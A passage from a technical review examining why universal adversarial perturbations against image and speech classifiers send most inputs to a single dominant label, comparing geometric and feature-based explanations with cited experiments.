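Cao and Gong (2017), in *Mitigating Evasion Attacks to Deep Neural Networks via Region-based Classification*, found a similar result on MNIST. They used targeted attacks to make a network label an image of a 0 as each of the other nine digits. Around each altered image, they sampled 10,000 points by changing every pixel by up to 0.3 on a scale of 0 to 1. For most of the altered images, the network labelled the majority of these points "0", so the attacks had reached regions that made up only a minority of the surrounding space. The test used a single original image and targeted attacks, so it shows that this can happen but not how often it happens in universal attacks.

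### How far a region stretches

An attacker who can choose between even a few directions has a large advantage over random noise. Fawzi, Moosavi-Dezfooli and Frossard (2016) proved in *Robustness of classifiers* that when boundaries are flat enough, a perturbation in a random direction must be about √d times as long as the shortest one that changes the label, where d is the number of input dimensions. If the attacker can pick the best combination of m random directions, the factor falls to about √(d/m).

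Moosavi-Dezfooli and colleagues report that a random perturbation needs a length of about 20,000 to succeed on most ImageNet photos, while their universal perturbation had a length of 2,000. By the formula of Fawzi and colleagues, the required length falls with the square root of the number of random directions an attacker can combine. An attacker who targets one photo could therefore get down to 2,000 by combining 100 random directions, so the volume of a region is a poor guide to what such a search can reach.

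Fort, Cubuk and colleagues (2022), in *What does a deep neural network confidently perceive?*, used this kind of search to measure the regions themselves. They took a CIFAR-10 training image, which consists of 3,072 numbers, and allowed it to change only along a limited set of random directions. Within that slice of the input space, they searched for a point that the network gave a chosen label with at least 50% probability. They then increased the number of directions until the search reliably succeeded. A region is broad if the search needs few directions to reach it, and they define its effective dimension as 3,072 minus the number needed.

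All ten labels had effective dimensions above 3,000, so fewer than 72 random directions were enough to reach any of them. By this measure every label's region is large, and the search finds regions that random sampling would probably miss. A dominant label's region would have to be larger still. But the search had no distance limit within a slice, so it could move much farther from the starting image than a universal attack is allowed to.

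### What "large" would have to mean

The surviving version of the hypothesis concerns the space near natural inputs and a limited set of directions within it. In this version, a label is dominant if the attack can reach its region from many natural inputs by moving them all in roughly the same direction.

The size of a dominant label's region does not by itself explain why one perturbation can push many different inputs into it. A universal perturbation moves every input in the same direction, so it also matters whether the boundaries near different inputs face in similar directions. Similarly, every coastal village on an island is close to a much larger sea, but if all the villages moved a mile east, only those on the east coast would end up in the water.

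Researchers could test the part about size by repeating the slice experiment with a length limit equal to that of a universal perturbation. For each label, they would start from many natural images and record how many random directions the search needs. They would then run many untargeted universal attacks and check whether the labels that need the fewest directions are the dominant ones. The directions need to be random. A universal perturbation carries images into the dominant label's region, so measuring size along that perturbation would make the region look large by definition.

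The test could also compare networks. Fort and colleagues measured similar effective dimensions in two networks trained separately on CIFAR-10. If the length-limited measurements are equally stable across networks and determine which label is dominant, two such networks should usually have the same dominant label.

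## The view that boundaries share directions tied to particular classes

A single perturbation can carry many images across a boundary only if the boundaries near those images face similar directions. Moosavi-Dezfooli and colleagues inferred that they do, because their universal perturbation was only a tenth as long as the random perturbations needed to fool a network on most ImageNet photos. If the boundaries near different images faced unrelated directions, the universal and random perturbations would have to be about equally long.

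To explain dominant labels, this view claims that the boundaries near most inputs are easy to cross along the same few directions, and that each of these directions leads to a particular class. The evidence for the first claim is stronger.

### Boundaries that face similar ways

The shortest perturbation that changes an image's label meets the boundary at a right angle, and its direction is called a normal. Moosavi-Dezfooli and colleagues computed normals for CaffeNet on validation images, scaled each one to length 1 and collected them as the columns of a matrix. They then applied singular value decomposition, which finds the direction that accounts for as much of the columns as possible, then the best direction at right angles to the first, and so on. Each direction has a singular value that measures how much it accounts for. The faster these values fall, the fewer directions are needed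 to account for most of the normals.

CaffeNet's singular values fell quickly, while those of random columns fell slowly. All the combinations of the top 100 directions therefore form a small subspace that captures much of how the boundaries are oriented. A random vector of length 2,000 from this subspace fooled the network on nearly 38% of a separate set of images, compared with 10% for ordinary random vectors of that length.

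A rough calculation shows that flat boundaries could produce the 38%. Ordinary random vectors need a length of about 20,000 to fool the network, which is √d times the distance to the nearest boundary, where d is the number of input dimensions. For images of this size √d is about 390, so the nearest boundary is typically about 50 away. A random vector of length 2,000 spread over 100 directions has a component of about 200, positive or negative, along any one of them. If that component follows a normal distribution with a mean of zero and a standard deviation of 200, it exceeds 50 about 40% of the time. The estimate assumes that all images are equally far from their boundaries. This is clearly wrong, because the same method predicts almost no fooling by ordinary random vectors.

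The calculation also implies that a random vector can push at most half the images, on average, across their nearest boundaries, because it is as likely to point away from a flat boundary as towards it. It can fool more than half only by pushing some of the others across a boundary other than the nearest. The universal perturbation fooled far more than half. Moosavi-Dezfooli and colleagues attribute the difference to their algorithm, which searches the subspace for an especially effective direction instead of picking one at random.

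Other networks also have such subspaces. Gupta, Sinha and colleagues (2019), in *A Method for Computing Class-wise Universal Adversarial Perturbations*, decomposed single-input perturbations for an MNIST network. Random vectors from the top five directions fooled it on 36% of images. After adversarial training, which teaches a network to label perturbed examples correctly, the figure dropped to 1.7%. The singular values also fell more slowly, which suggests that training had removed much of the sharing, although a network trained this way is harder to fool by any method.

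Two papers support different parts of this view. *Adversarial Training Without Input Gradients via Low-Rank Householder Expansions* (2026) identifies a small subspace from the structure of the network around each input. Removing the part of each perturbation that lies in this subspace cut the attack's success rate from 28.01% to 9.20%, while removing a random subspace of the same size cut it only to 25.42%. This shows that effective perturbations occupy few dimensions, but not that different inputs share them, because the method computes a new subspace for each input. *Low Rank Adaptation for Adversarial Perturbation* (2026) addresses sharing more directly. It builds a subspace from the gradients of a reference model on an auxiliary dataset, and finds that such subspaces transfer well to other architectures and datasets. It suggests that this happens because models trained on natural images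 learn similar low-level features.

### How curved boundaries help a single perturbation

Moosavi-Dezfooli, Fawzi and colleagues (2017), in *Analysis of universal adversarial perturbations*, tried to prove that shared directions lead to small universal perturbations. They began with linear classifiers, whose boundaries are flat. The normal to the boundary between two classes is the difference between their weight vectors, so with k classes all the normals lie in a subspace of at most k − 1 dimensions. For ImageNet, that is at most 999 dimensions out of about 150,000. Because the subspace is so small, there is guaranteed to be a fairly small perturbation that fools the classifier on most inputs.

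But this guarantee doesn't specify the direction's sign, so some inputs change label when the attacker adds v and others only when the attacker subtracts it. For example, if a linear classifier separates equal numbers of cats and dogs, adding v can push every cat over the boundary to dog, but it pushes every dog further into its own region, so v fools only half the inputs. A second difficulty is that deep networks' normals need more dimensions than there are classes, so the flat theorem gives lengths much greater than real attacks need.

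Curvature helps with both problems. A boundary is positively curved along a direction if it bends around the input, as the wall of a round room bends around a person inside. Someone who stands a metre from that wall and walks parallel to the nearest stretch of it will reach the wall whether they go left or right, and sooner in a smaller room. They would never reach a straight wall this way. If the boundaries near most inputs are positively curved along the same direction, one long enough step along it crosses all of them, even if their normals are unrelated.

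The theorem gives a length that is enough:

$$\rho = \frac{1}{\kappa}\sqrt{\frac{2\ln(2/\delta)}{m}} + \frac{1}{\sqrt{\kappa}}$$

Lengths are in multiples of the distance from an input to its nearest boundary, which the theorem takes to be the same for all inputs. The symbols are:

- κ is a lower limit on how sharply the boundary bends around the input.
- m is the number of dimensions in the shared subspace.
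- δ is a share of inputs that the perturbation may fail to fool.
- β, which isn't in the formula, is the share of directions in the subspace that may lack the required curvature.

If these conditions hold out to a distance of ρ, some perturbation no longer than ρ changes the label of at least a fraction 1 − δ − β of the inputs. The second term in ρ is roughly the distance an input must move to reach the boundary if it moves exactly parallel to the boundary's nearest part. The first term allows for a random step that points partly away from the boundary. It shrinks as m grows, because a random vector in many dimensions rarely has a large component along any one of them. The proof averages the fooling rate over random vectors from the subspace, and at least one vector must do as well as the average.

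With m = 100, δ = 0.10, β = 0.05 and a gentle curvature of κ = 0.01, the first term is about 24.5 and the second is 10, so a perturbation about 34 times as long as the distance to the nearest boundary fools at least 85% of inputs. For flat boundaries whose normals all lie in 100 dimensions, the corresponding theorem needs about 110 times that distance to reach 85%, and even then some inputs may need v and others −v. The actual perturbation for CaffeNet was about 40 times that distance. The curvature here is an assumed value, not one measured for CaffeNet, but the example shows how little curvature would be enough.

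To test the theorem, Moosavi-Dezfooli and colleagues measured curvature at 100 boundary points of LeNet, a small network trained on CIFAR-10, and kept the directions with the largest average curvature. The boundaries near 1,000 validation images also curved positively along most directions in the subspace these directions span. Random vectors from this subspace fooled nearly 85% of validation images, at a fifth of the length that ordinary noise needs. This is well above the half that a random vector could fool if the nearest boundaries were flat. Vectors from the subspace of normals fooled fewer images. The result roughly matched that of the original attack, which needed at least 2,000 training images.

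Newer measurements complicate this account. In *The geometry of neural network decision boundaries*, Paiton, Schultheiss and colleagues (2026) studied ResNets, a more modern type of network, on CIFAR-10. Around each image, they searched for a series of directions, all at right angles to each other, in which the boundary was as close as possible. They found both positive and negative curvature at every boundary point, and more extreme curvature in these directions than in random ones. But in normally trained networks, the average curvature tended to be negative, meaning the boundary bends away from the image.

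A negative average curvature is compatible with the theorem, which requires positive curvature only in a small shared subspace. The average was also negative among the directions in which the boundary was closest, which is harder to reconcile with the theorem. However, Paiton and colleagues found those directions separately for each image, so they may not be the shared ones. No one has tested whether the boundaries of these ResNets curve positively along directions that many images share.

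*Optimism in the Face of Adversity* (2020), a review of work on adversarial robustness, adds that curved boundaries aren't always easier to attack, because that depends on how far away they are. It also notes that universal perturbations lie mostly in the shared directions of high curvature. However, neither the theorem nor the LeNet experiment addresses which labels the fooled images receive. The theorem counts an input as fooled whichever class it enters, so a perturbation could satisfy it even if the images ended up with hundreds of different labels.

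### How a direction can lead to one class

In *With Friends Like These, Who Needs Adversaries?*, Jetley, Lord and Torr (2018) linked directions of boundary curvature to particular classes. For each class j, they took images that the network did not label j, used DeepFool to reach the boundary with j, and averaged the curvature there. They expected positively curved directions to push images into class j, negatively curved ones to push images out of it, and flat ones to have almost no effect. The logits they measured on several networks and image collections followed this pattern.

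They then plotted the logits for individual images. One direction for a CIFAR-10 network was a faint pattern of streaks. As they added more of it to a picture of a bird, the frog logit rose until the network classified the picture as a frog. The curves for other images were higher or lower but had nearly the same shape, so the pattern added about the same amount to the frog logit whatever else the picture contained.

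This suggests a simple approximation for the logit of class k:

$$z_k(x+v) \approx z_k(x) + g_k(v)$$

Here z_k(x) is the original logit and g_k(v) is the change that the perturbation causes, which does not depend on the image x. An input with the label c therefore switches to class a once g_a(v) − g_c(v) exceeds c's original lead over a, provided that no third class overtakes both.

Suppose a step of size t along some direction changes the cat logit by −t², leaves the dog logit unchanged and changes the ship logit by +2t². The table shows what happens to five inputs.

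| Original logits (cat, dog, ship) | Original label | Step of 1 | Step of 2 | Step of 2.5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 9, 4, 2 | cat | cat | ship | ship |
| 7, 3, 5 | cat | ship | ship | ship |
| 2, 9, 3 | dog | dog | ship | ship |
| 5, 12, 1 | dog | dog | dog | ship |
| 4, 3, 8 | ship | ship | ship | ship |

A step of 2 lowers the cat logit by 4 and raises the ship logit by 8, so ship gains 12 on cat and 8 on dog. Ship then overtakes the original label in three of the four inputs that weren't ships. The fourth, a dog, has a lead of 11 over ship and needs a larger step to change its label. The inputs start with quite different logits, but they all end up with the same label because the perturbation changes their logits by the same amounts.

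A direction can have a large effect on a network's outputs without fooling it. A pattern that raised every logit by 50 would change no labels, because a label changes only when some logits move more than others. *Art of singular vectors and universal adversarial perturbations* (2017) builds attacks from the singular vectors of individual network layers, and reports that a higher singular value for a layer did not necessarily go with a higher fooling rate. The need for logits to change by different amounts may partly explain this result.

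### Why networks respond to these directions

If adding a faint pattern of streaks makes a network classify a bird as a frog, the network may also use such patterns to recognise real frogs. Jetley and colleagues tested this by keeping only the part of each image that lay along a chosen set of directions, then had the network classify the result. A fairly small number of the most curved directions per class was often enough to recover most of the network's accuracy, with nearly the same results on training and test images. The flattest directions were much less useful. The researchers got similar results with singular vectors of DeepFool perturbations, which are easier to compute than the curvature directions.

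They also restricted DeepFool to different subspaces, and it needed the smallest perturbations in those that preserved the recognisable object. The directions that help the network tell classes apart are therefore largely the ones an attacker can use to confuse it.

An experiment with AlexNet tested whether removing some of these directions protects the network. Shrinking each ImageNet photo from 227 to 200 pixels a side and enlarging it again removed fine detail and lowered accuracy from 57.75% to 55.80%. Perturbations made for the original network then changed 32.75% of labels, down from 100%. But when Jetley and colleagues multiplied the same perturbations by ten, which left them still far smaller than the images, 97.65% of labels changed, so most of the apparent protection had come from weakening the perturbations.

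These experiments suggest that a direction might be tied to a class because the network learned during training to treat that pattern as evidence for the class. Jetley and colleagues say this explains dominant labels, which they call "a manifestation of the targeting of particular classes by particular directions". However, they chose a target class before computing each set of curvature directions, so the link between direction and class was partly built into the method. They also didn't run an untargeted universal attack and count the labels it produced.

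### The speech network's singular vectors

Vadillo and colleagues looked for the link without choosing a class first. They ran untargeted DeepFool on individual speech clips and recorded how each perturbation changed the clip's frequency features, a 99-by-40 grid of numbers. They then computed the singular vectors of these changes. As a control, they repeated the procedure with random noise in place of the DeepFool perturbations.

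In the raw sound, the singular values of the DeepFool perturbations fell about as slowly as those of the noise, so there was no sign of a small shared subspace. In the frequency features, the singular values fell quickly for both. A rapid fall is therefore weak evidence about decision boundaries here, because the conversion to frequency features can cause it for noise as well.

Vadillo and colleagues drew random vectors from the subspace of each set's leading singular vectors and scaled them to a length of 100, roughly the size of the change that their universal perturbations caused in the same features. With up to 100 singular vectors from the DeepFool perturbations, the fooling rate averaged about 48%, against 17% for the control. With 500, the DeepFool rate fell to about 18%, so the later vectors added little and diluted the effect of the earlier ones.

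The researchers then used the singular vectors one at a time as perturbations and counted the wrong labels. The first 50 were the most effective. For 84% of these DeepFool vectors, more than half of the fooled clips received the label "left" or "unknown", the dominant labels in the universal attacks. This was true of only 32% of the first 50 control vectors. The two labels made up over 80% of the wrong labels for 62% of the DeepFool vectors, while they made up more than 70% for only 2% of the control vectors.

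This is the most direct evidence that shared directions lead to dominant labels, but it has limits. Even the control figure is high compared with the roughly 18% of fooled clips that the two labels would get together if the clips were spread evenly over the eleven wrong labels, so the network seems to lean towards these labels under fairly ordinary noise too. The researchers also added the vectors directly to the frequency features, and there may be no sound that would produce exactly those changes. Finally, the singular vectors summarise attacks that moved each clip towards its nearest boundary. If "left" and "unknown" were often the nearest classes, the vectors would naturally point to them.

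### Reversing the perturbation

Reversing the sign of a perturbation tests whether the network responds linearly. In a linear classifier, every change in the class scores also reverses, so g_k(−v) = −g_k(v), and the class that gains the most from v loses the most from −v. Suppose the changes in the ship example were linear, with −2t for cat and +4t for ship. A step of +2 would have the same effect as before and turn three of the four other inputs into ships. A step of −2 would raise the cat score by 4 and lower the ship score by 8, so the cats and dogs would keep their labels and the one real ship would become a cat. Under a linear model, v and −v should therefore have different dominant labels.

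Jetley and colleagues found nearly the opposite. Along the directions they studied, adding and subtracting the pattern had similar effects on the logits, and large steps either way led to the same class. They relate this symmetry to contrast. A black bird and a white bird against a blue sky are both birds, so a useful detector of edges or textures often has to ignore which side is lighter.

They point out that MNIST may be an exception, because its digits always have the same contrast with their background. Another MNIST result is consistent with this. Gupta and colleagues fitted a flat surface to each of 81 boundaries between pairs of digits, and 38 of the fits had an R² of at least 0.9, where 1 is a perfect fit. A linear model therefore describes some MNIST boundaries better than it describes the curved directions of a network trained on photographs.

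The symmetry is only approximate, partly because images already contain some of the pattern. Suppose the frog logit rises with the square of the amount of the pattern, and an image starts with an amount of 0.5. Adding 3 raises the logit by 3.5² − 0.5² = 12, and subtracting 3 raises it by 2.5² − 0.5² = 6. Adding 1 would raise it by 2, and subtracting 1 would leave it unchanged. So g_k depends a little on the image, and v and −v have similar effects only when the step is long compared with the amount already there.

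There is also a selection effect. Jetley and colleagues ranked directions by curvature, so their method would tend to miss directions along which the logits change linearly, since these have no curvature. DeepFool's singular vectors gave similar accuracy results, which reduces this concern but doesn't remove it.

The speech data could provide a better test. The sign of a singular vector is arbitrary, and Vadillo and colleagues plotted the labels for each vector at +100 and at −100. But we can't tell from the percentages they report how often a vector kept the same leading label when its sign changed. The most direct test would be to reverse ordinary universal perturbations and compare the dominant labels before and after on the same inputs. If the labels usually matched, a linear explanation would be hard to defend.

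### Whether shared geometry picks the label

The additive model explains why inputs with different original labels end up in the same class, and why members of that class keep their label. It is also consistent with random noise failing to produce "brain coral" on VGG16, since noise spreads its length over all directions and most of them are flat.

This view doesn't explain why brain coral is the dominant label. Jetley and colleagues could compute directions for each class, so a network also has directions towards frog, ship and other classes, and an untargeted attack could follow any of them. If we learn g_k only by applying a universal perturbation and seeing that brain coral's logit rises the most, then saying that the perturbation raises that logit the most only restates the result.

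Shared directions between networks don't determine the label either. Moosavi-Dezfooli and colleagues found that some directions were nearly the same in the curved subspaces of LeNet and NiN, another CIFAR-10 network. But the nine ImageNet networks in the *FG-UAP* experiment had seven different top labels. Two networks may respond strongly to the same pattern but link it to different classes, or they may have the same set of directions but differ in which is strongest.

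The wrong classes near a single image also vary more than the simplest version of the view would suggest. Paiton and colleagues found 50 directions around each image and recorded the wrong class that each one led to. In normally trained networks, these directions led to few classes for cars and to more for trucks. A universal perturbation has to favour one of several nearby wrong classes for many images at once.

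To predict the dominant label from this view, researchers would have to estimate, without running an untargeted universal attack, how far a perturbation of limited size can raise each class's logit above the others. The dominant label should be the class with the greatest possible gain, after allowing for the leads it has to overcome. A class that usually starts close behind needs a smaller gain, which could favour a class near the average of the others. Researchers could also quickly check the additive model by giving the network the perturbation alone. If the model holds even for a blank input with no strong label of its own, the network should choose the class whose logit the perturbation raises most.

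## The view that the perturbation itself looks like the dominant class

A network shown only a universal perturbation usually assigns it the dominant label. For all nine ImageNet networks in *FG-UAP*, the label of the perturbation alone was also the most frequent label among the perturbed photos. VGG16, for example, classifies its perturbation, a faint texture, as "brain coral", its dominant label in that attack.

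On this view, an untargeted attack finds a pattern that the network assigns to one class, and the pattern outweighs the rest of the photo. There is good evidence that this happens, but it is less clear whether it explains which class becomes dominant.

### Which of two inputs decides the label

Zhang, Benz and colleagues proposed this view in their 2020 paper *Understanding Adversarial Examples from the Mutual Influence of Images and Perturbations*. They argued that universal perturbations contain features (patterns that a network treats as evidence for a class) and that images behave like noise to them. Jetley and colleagues had already linked such features to curved directions, but this view does not depend on curvature.

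To measure how much each part of a perturbed image contributes to the output, Zhang and colleagues take any two inputs a and b and add them to get c. They give the network all three and record the logits for every class, not just the highest one. They then calculate the Pearson correlation between the logits of a and those of c:

$$r_{a,c} = \frac{\mathrm{cov}(L_a, L_c)}{\sigma_{L_a}\,\sigma_{L_c}}$$

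Here L is a list of logits and σ is its standard deviation. The correlation is 1 if the two lists rise and fall together perfectly from class to class, and 0 if they have no linear relationship. The correlation for b is calculated the same way, and the input with the higher correlation has contributed more to the result.

They first tried this with pairs of ordinary photos. In one example, the logits of the two photos' sum had a correlation of 0.88 with those of one photo and 0.19 with those of the other. The network labelled the sum "wood rabbit", the same as the first photo. They then tested 1,000 pairs on VGG19. In 445 of them, the sum received the label of one of the two photos, and in 96% of those cases it was the photo whose logits correlated more strongly with the sum's. In the other 555, the sum received a third label.

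The wood rabbit example also shows that the additive model of logits is only approximate. The logits of two unrelated photos are almost uncorrelated, so if they added up, the squares of the two correlations would total 1. They total about 0.81, so roughly a fifth of the variation in the sum's logits comes from interaction between the photos.

### Universal and single-input perturbations compared

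The researchers next replaced the second photo with different kinds of perturbation, using Gaussian noise as a baseline. When the noise had a standard deviation of 0.1 on a pixel scale of 0 to 1, it contributed little, and the logits of the noisy photo still had a 0.91 correlation with those of the original.

When a targeted universal perturbation, built to make VGG19 classify images as "sea lion", was added to a photo, the resulting logits followed those of the perturbation and had a correlation close to 0 with the photo's own logits. The photo had about as little influence as the noise had before, which is why Zhang and colleagues compare images to noise.

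An untargeted universal perturbation also had more influence than the photo, but by a smaller margin. The claim is therefore weaker for untargeted attacks, which are the ones whose dominant labels need explaining.

With single-input perturbations, by contrast, the photo's logits remained the better guide to the output even though the label changed, and the perturbation's own logits were only weakly related to the output. Zhang and colleagues suggest that such a perturbation forms features only when combined with its particular photo. They acknowledge that this breaks their method's assumption that the photo and the perturbation are independent inputs.

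Park, Wei and colleagues (2021), in *On Distinctive Properties of Universal Perturbations*, found further evidence for this difference by shifting perturbations horizontally and vertically over the photos. They used targeted perturbations and a network that sorts photos into ten broad classes such as birds, boats and fruit. After a shift of more than eight pixels, the success rate of single-input perturbations fell to 10%, the level of chance, while universal perturbations kept some of their effect. A perturbation that works by altering the outline of one particular ear should fail once it is moved off the ear, but one that contains its own pattern can work almost anywhere.

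If photos act as noise, an attacker should be able to build a universal perturbation from photos unrelated to the network's training data. Zhang and colleagues tested this by building targeted perturbations for eight classes. On VGG16, perturbations built from ImageNet photos sent 75.0% of the test images to the target class. With three other photo collections, the figure was between 73.4% and 75.1%. Plain white images and Gaussian noise worked less well, probably because the perturbation has to compete with the kinds of patterns found in real photos and can't be optimized for that on a blank background.

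### The logits of the perturbation alone

In 2021 Zhang and colleagues, largely the same team, used this approach to explain dominant labels. They gave VGG16 an untargeted perturbation by itself and ranked the classes by logit. They then averaged the logits of all the perturbed validation photos and ranked the classes by those averages. The two rankings were nearly the same, and most of the top-ranked classes were also among the labels that the perturbed photos received most often.

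Averaging makes this match less surprising. ImageNet's validation set has equal numbers of photos from 1,000 classes, so the photos' own logits should roughly even out, and anything the perturbation adds to every photo's logits will stand out. The average also hides how strongly each photo's own content counteracts the perturbation.

In *Dominant Patterns*, Ye, Qin and colleagues (2021) made the resemblance the goal of the attack. They adjusted a perturbation until the logits of perturbed photos pointed in nearly the same direction as those of the perturbation alone. Their objective doesn't use the photos' original labels or any target class. The table shows results on 10,000 ImageNet photos they had not used to build the perturbations.

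| Network | Label of the perturbation alone | Network's confidence in that label | Share of all perturbed photos with that label | Fooling ratio |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| VGG16 | sock | 99.95% | 84.11% | 97.40% |
| VGG19 | common iguana | 100.00% | 92.93% | 97.45% |
| ResNet152 | theater curtain | 99.45% | 84.40% | 94.17% |
| DenseNet121 | carton | 93.93% | 77.51% | 95.61% |

Making the output follow the perturbation is therefore enough to fool a network on almost every photo. But VGG16 classifies its perturbation as a sock and VGG19 classifies its own as an iguana, whereas both classify the one in *FG-UAP* as brain coral. The same network can have several patterns that override the content of photos, each resembling a different class. Because they all have this resemblance, it cannot explain why an attack produces one rather than another.

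Zhang and colleagues had less success with a similar objective. Its perturbations fooled VGG19 on 91.1% of photos, compared with 96.4% for their usual objective, which moves each photo's logits away from their original direction. On ResNet152, the rates were 80.2% and 90.2%. Ye and colleagues may have done better because they optimised for longer. They made ten passes over 40,000 photos in batches of 32, or 12,500 steps, while Zhang and colleagues describe a run of 1,000. The usual objective produces perturbations that resemble their dominant class, even though resemblance is not part of the objective.

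### Growing influence in deeper layers

A photo's pixels vary far more than the perturbation's, so the perturbation has to gain influence somewhere between the input and the logits. To find where, Zhang and colleagues recorded how each layer of a network responds to a photo, a perturbation and the two together, using 100 photos. In the first few layers, the response to the perturbed photo was more like the response to the photo alone. In most later layers, especially near the end of the network, it was more like the response to the perturbation alone. Ye and colleagues found the same shift in VGG19 with 10,000 photos and a different measure of similarity.

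The attack in *FG-UAP* works directly on the last-layer features. If h(x) is the list of features for photo x, and δ is the perturbation, the attack minimises the cosine similarity

$$\frac{h(x)\cdot h(x+\delta)}{\|h(x)\|\,\|h(x+\delta)\|}$$

averaged over many photos. This is 1 when the two lists of features point in the same direction and 0 when they are at right angles. The objective rewards moving each photo away from its original features, but it doesn't say where the photo should go. The photos could scatter in all directions, yet they gather around the direction of the perturbation's own features.

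As an invented example, suppose a cat photo has the features (10, 0, 0) and a dog photo has (0, 10, 0), giving them a cosine similarity of 0. A perturbation adds 30 to the third feature of both, giving (10, 0, 30) and (0, 10, 30). Each photo's similarity to its original features falls from 1 to about 0.32, which is the goal of the attack. But the two photos now have a similarity of 0.90 to each other, and about 0.95 to the perturbation's own features, (0, 0, 30). Adding the same large change to every photo moves their features away from the originals and closer together, and photos whose features point in nearly the same direction will usually get the same label.

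*FG-UAP* connects this to neural collapse, in which all images of a class have nearly identical features. A perturbation that fools a network on one photo of a terrier should then fool it on most others, so an attack should need very few photos. When the researchers built perturbations from one photo per class instead of 50, the fooling ratio fell by at most 0.76 percentage points on six networks.

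They also report that features cluster even more tightly by class after the attack. This is weaker evidence, because they grouped the perturbed photos by predicted label, and photos that share a predicted label tend to have similar features anyway.

### Does the perturbation work through a few strong features?

*Democratic Training Against Universal Adversarial Perturbations* proposes that a universal perturbation activates a small number of features so strongly that they decide the label. To measure this, the researchers convert the activity of a layer's neurons into positive shares that add up to 1, using the softmax function, and calculate the entropy

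$$H = -\sum_k p_k \log p_k$$

where p is the share of neuron k. Entropy is high when many neurons are about equally active and low when a few are much more active than the rest. Four neurons with equal activity have an entropy of 1.39, for example, while activities of 5, 1, 1 and 1 give only 0.26.

The researchers measured the entropy of clean photos, photos with a targeted universal perturbation, and the perturbation alone. In the early layers, the clean and perturbed photos had similar entropy. In the deepest layers, the entropy of the perturbed photos was clearly lower and close to that of the perturbation alone. As a defence, they created images with unusually low entropy and trained networks to label them correctly. Across seven networks, this cut the average success rate of targeted universal attacks from 79.4% to 2.8%, while accuracy on clean photos fell by about two percentage points.

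The pattern is less clear for untargeted attacks. On VGG19, the entropy of photos with an untargeted universal perturbation was not clearly separated from that of clean photos. The defence also helped less, reducing the average fooling ratio on six networks from 90.7% to 30.0%.

Low entropy isn't necessary for targeted attacks either. A version of the attack on ResNet50 that also kept the entropy high succeeded on 75.9% of photos, compared with 76.4% for the version that ignored entropy. The entropy with this perturbation was 7.07, almost the same as the 7.1 for clean photos. A perturbation can therefore determine the label without concentrating a layer's activity in a few neurons, and low entropy may just be a common side effect.

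### Building a perturbation from resemblance alone

For their speech network, Vadillo and colleagues tracked three quantities while each of their ten universal perturbations took shape: the fooling ratio, the share of clips that the network wrongly gave the dominant label, and the network's confidence that the perturbation by itself belonged to the dominant class. During the first pass over the training clips, the three rose together. The average correlations were:

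- 0.79 between the fooling ratio and the confidence
- 0.87 between the fooling ratio and the dominant label's share
- 0.91 between the dominant label's share and the confidence

These correlations can't show that resemblance causes the fooling. Each perturbation starts at zero and grows, so any two effects that increase with its size will be correlated. The fooling ratio also includes the clips that receive the dominant label, so it is linked by definition to how many clips receive that label.

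Vadillo and colleagues therefore ran the experiment in reverse. They built perturbations only to make the network as confident as possible that the perturbation itself belonged to a chosen class. They made 100 for each of the twelve classes, starting from random noise and taking 100 optimisation steps, with the same length limit as in the universal attacks. The procedure used no speech clips, so it did not reward fooling the network on real recordings. They then added the perturbations to the test clips.

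| Chosen class | Average fooling ratio | Share of fooled clips given the chosen class |
|---|---|---|
| Left | 32.57% | 96% |
| Unknown | 30.31% | 95% |
| Up | 25.53% | 93% |
| Stop | 25.07% | 92% |
| No | 23.46% | 93% |
| Right | 23.25% | 92% |
| Go | 22.99% | 92% |
| Down | 22.56% | 87% |
| Off | 21.56% | 92% |
| On | 19.50% | 88% |
| Silence | 17.85% | 84% |
| Yes | 16.91% | 83% |

The perturbations for "left" came fairly close to the 38% average of the ordinary universal attacks, which, unlike them, used speech clips. For every chosen class, most of the fooled clips received that class's label. This is the strongest evidence for the view, because the resemblance came before the fooling.

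### How much the perturbation resembles real examples

A perturbation that one network labels "sea lion" may have little in common with real sea lions, because the resemblance depends largely on the network. Zhang and colleagues tested their sea lion perturbations on networks other than the ones they had attacked. The perturbation for AlexNet changed VGG16's labels for 60.43% of photos, but VGG16 labelled only 0.13% of the photos "sea lion". More of the effect carried over between the closely related VGG16 and VGG19. VGG16 labelled 44.53% of photos "sea lion" when given the perturbation for VGG19, and VGG19 labelled 13.69% that way when given the one for VGG16.

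People can nevertheless recognise some of these patterns. When Park and colleagues magnified their targeted universal perturbations, they could make out bird heads, cat faces, mushrooms and the outlines of cars. They then cut random patches from the perturbations and tested each one separately. The patches that most often produced the target label were those in which a person could most easily recognise the class. Perturbations made for a single input showed nothing recognisable when magnified.

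They then measured how much a new network could learn about the classes from the perturbations. The method comes from earlier work on single-input attacks:

1. Take a training photo, such as one of a dog, and pick a class at random, such as bird.
2. Add a perturbation that makes an existing network label the photo "bird".
3. Store the photo with the label "bird", although it still looks like a dog to a person.
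4. Train a new network on many such photos and test it on normal photos with correct labels.

Because the classes were chosen at random, a photo's original content is unrelated to its stored label. The new network therefore has to learn from the perturbations, and it will do well on normal photos only if real examples of each class contain the same patterns. It labelled 74.5% of normal photos correctly when trained with single-input perturbations, but only 23.2% when trained with universal ones, compared with 10% for guessing.

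A new network therefore learns less about birds from the perturbations in which people can see a bird. One possible reason is that a universal perturbation has to work on every photo, so it may repeat a few patterns that are strong enough to work on any background. Single-input perturbations can use many weaker clues that differ from photo to photo. Park and colleagues found that accuracy fell to 57.1% when each perturbation had to work on two photos, 34.3% for 16 and 19.1% for 256. Using a greater variety of universal perturbations improved accuracy only slightly, so lack of variety is not the main reason.

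However, the universal perturbations do contain some class information. In a stricter version of the test, the stored labels were arranged so that any remaining traces of the photo's true class would mislead the new network. It still reached 19.1%, compared with 26.5% in the standard version with the same type of perturbation. Both versions used only targeted perturbations. Park and colleagues expect untargeted ones to be similar, since they also push most images towards one class, but did not test this.

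### Unequal sensitivity

The reverse test on speech produced perturbations that resembled each of the twelve classes, so resemblance alone can't explain why ordinary attacks favour "left". Vadillo and colleagues propose that a network responds more strongly to the patterns it associates with some classes than with others, and that the class with the strongest response becomes dominant. A perturbation of limited size can then fool the network on more clips by imitating "left" than by imitating "yes".

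This would be circular if the only sign of high sensitivity were that a class became dominant. The reverse test avoids this because it ranks the classes without running an untargeted attack. Its top three classes are "left", "unknown" and "up", in that order. These are also the only classes that came first in any of the ten ordinary attacks, with "left" leading most often and "up" least often. A random ranking would have a 1 in 1,320 chance of putting those three classes first in the same order. The match is impressive, but it comes from one network with twelve classes.

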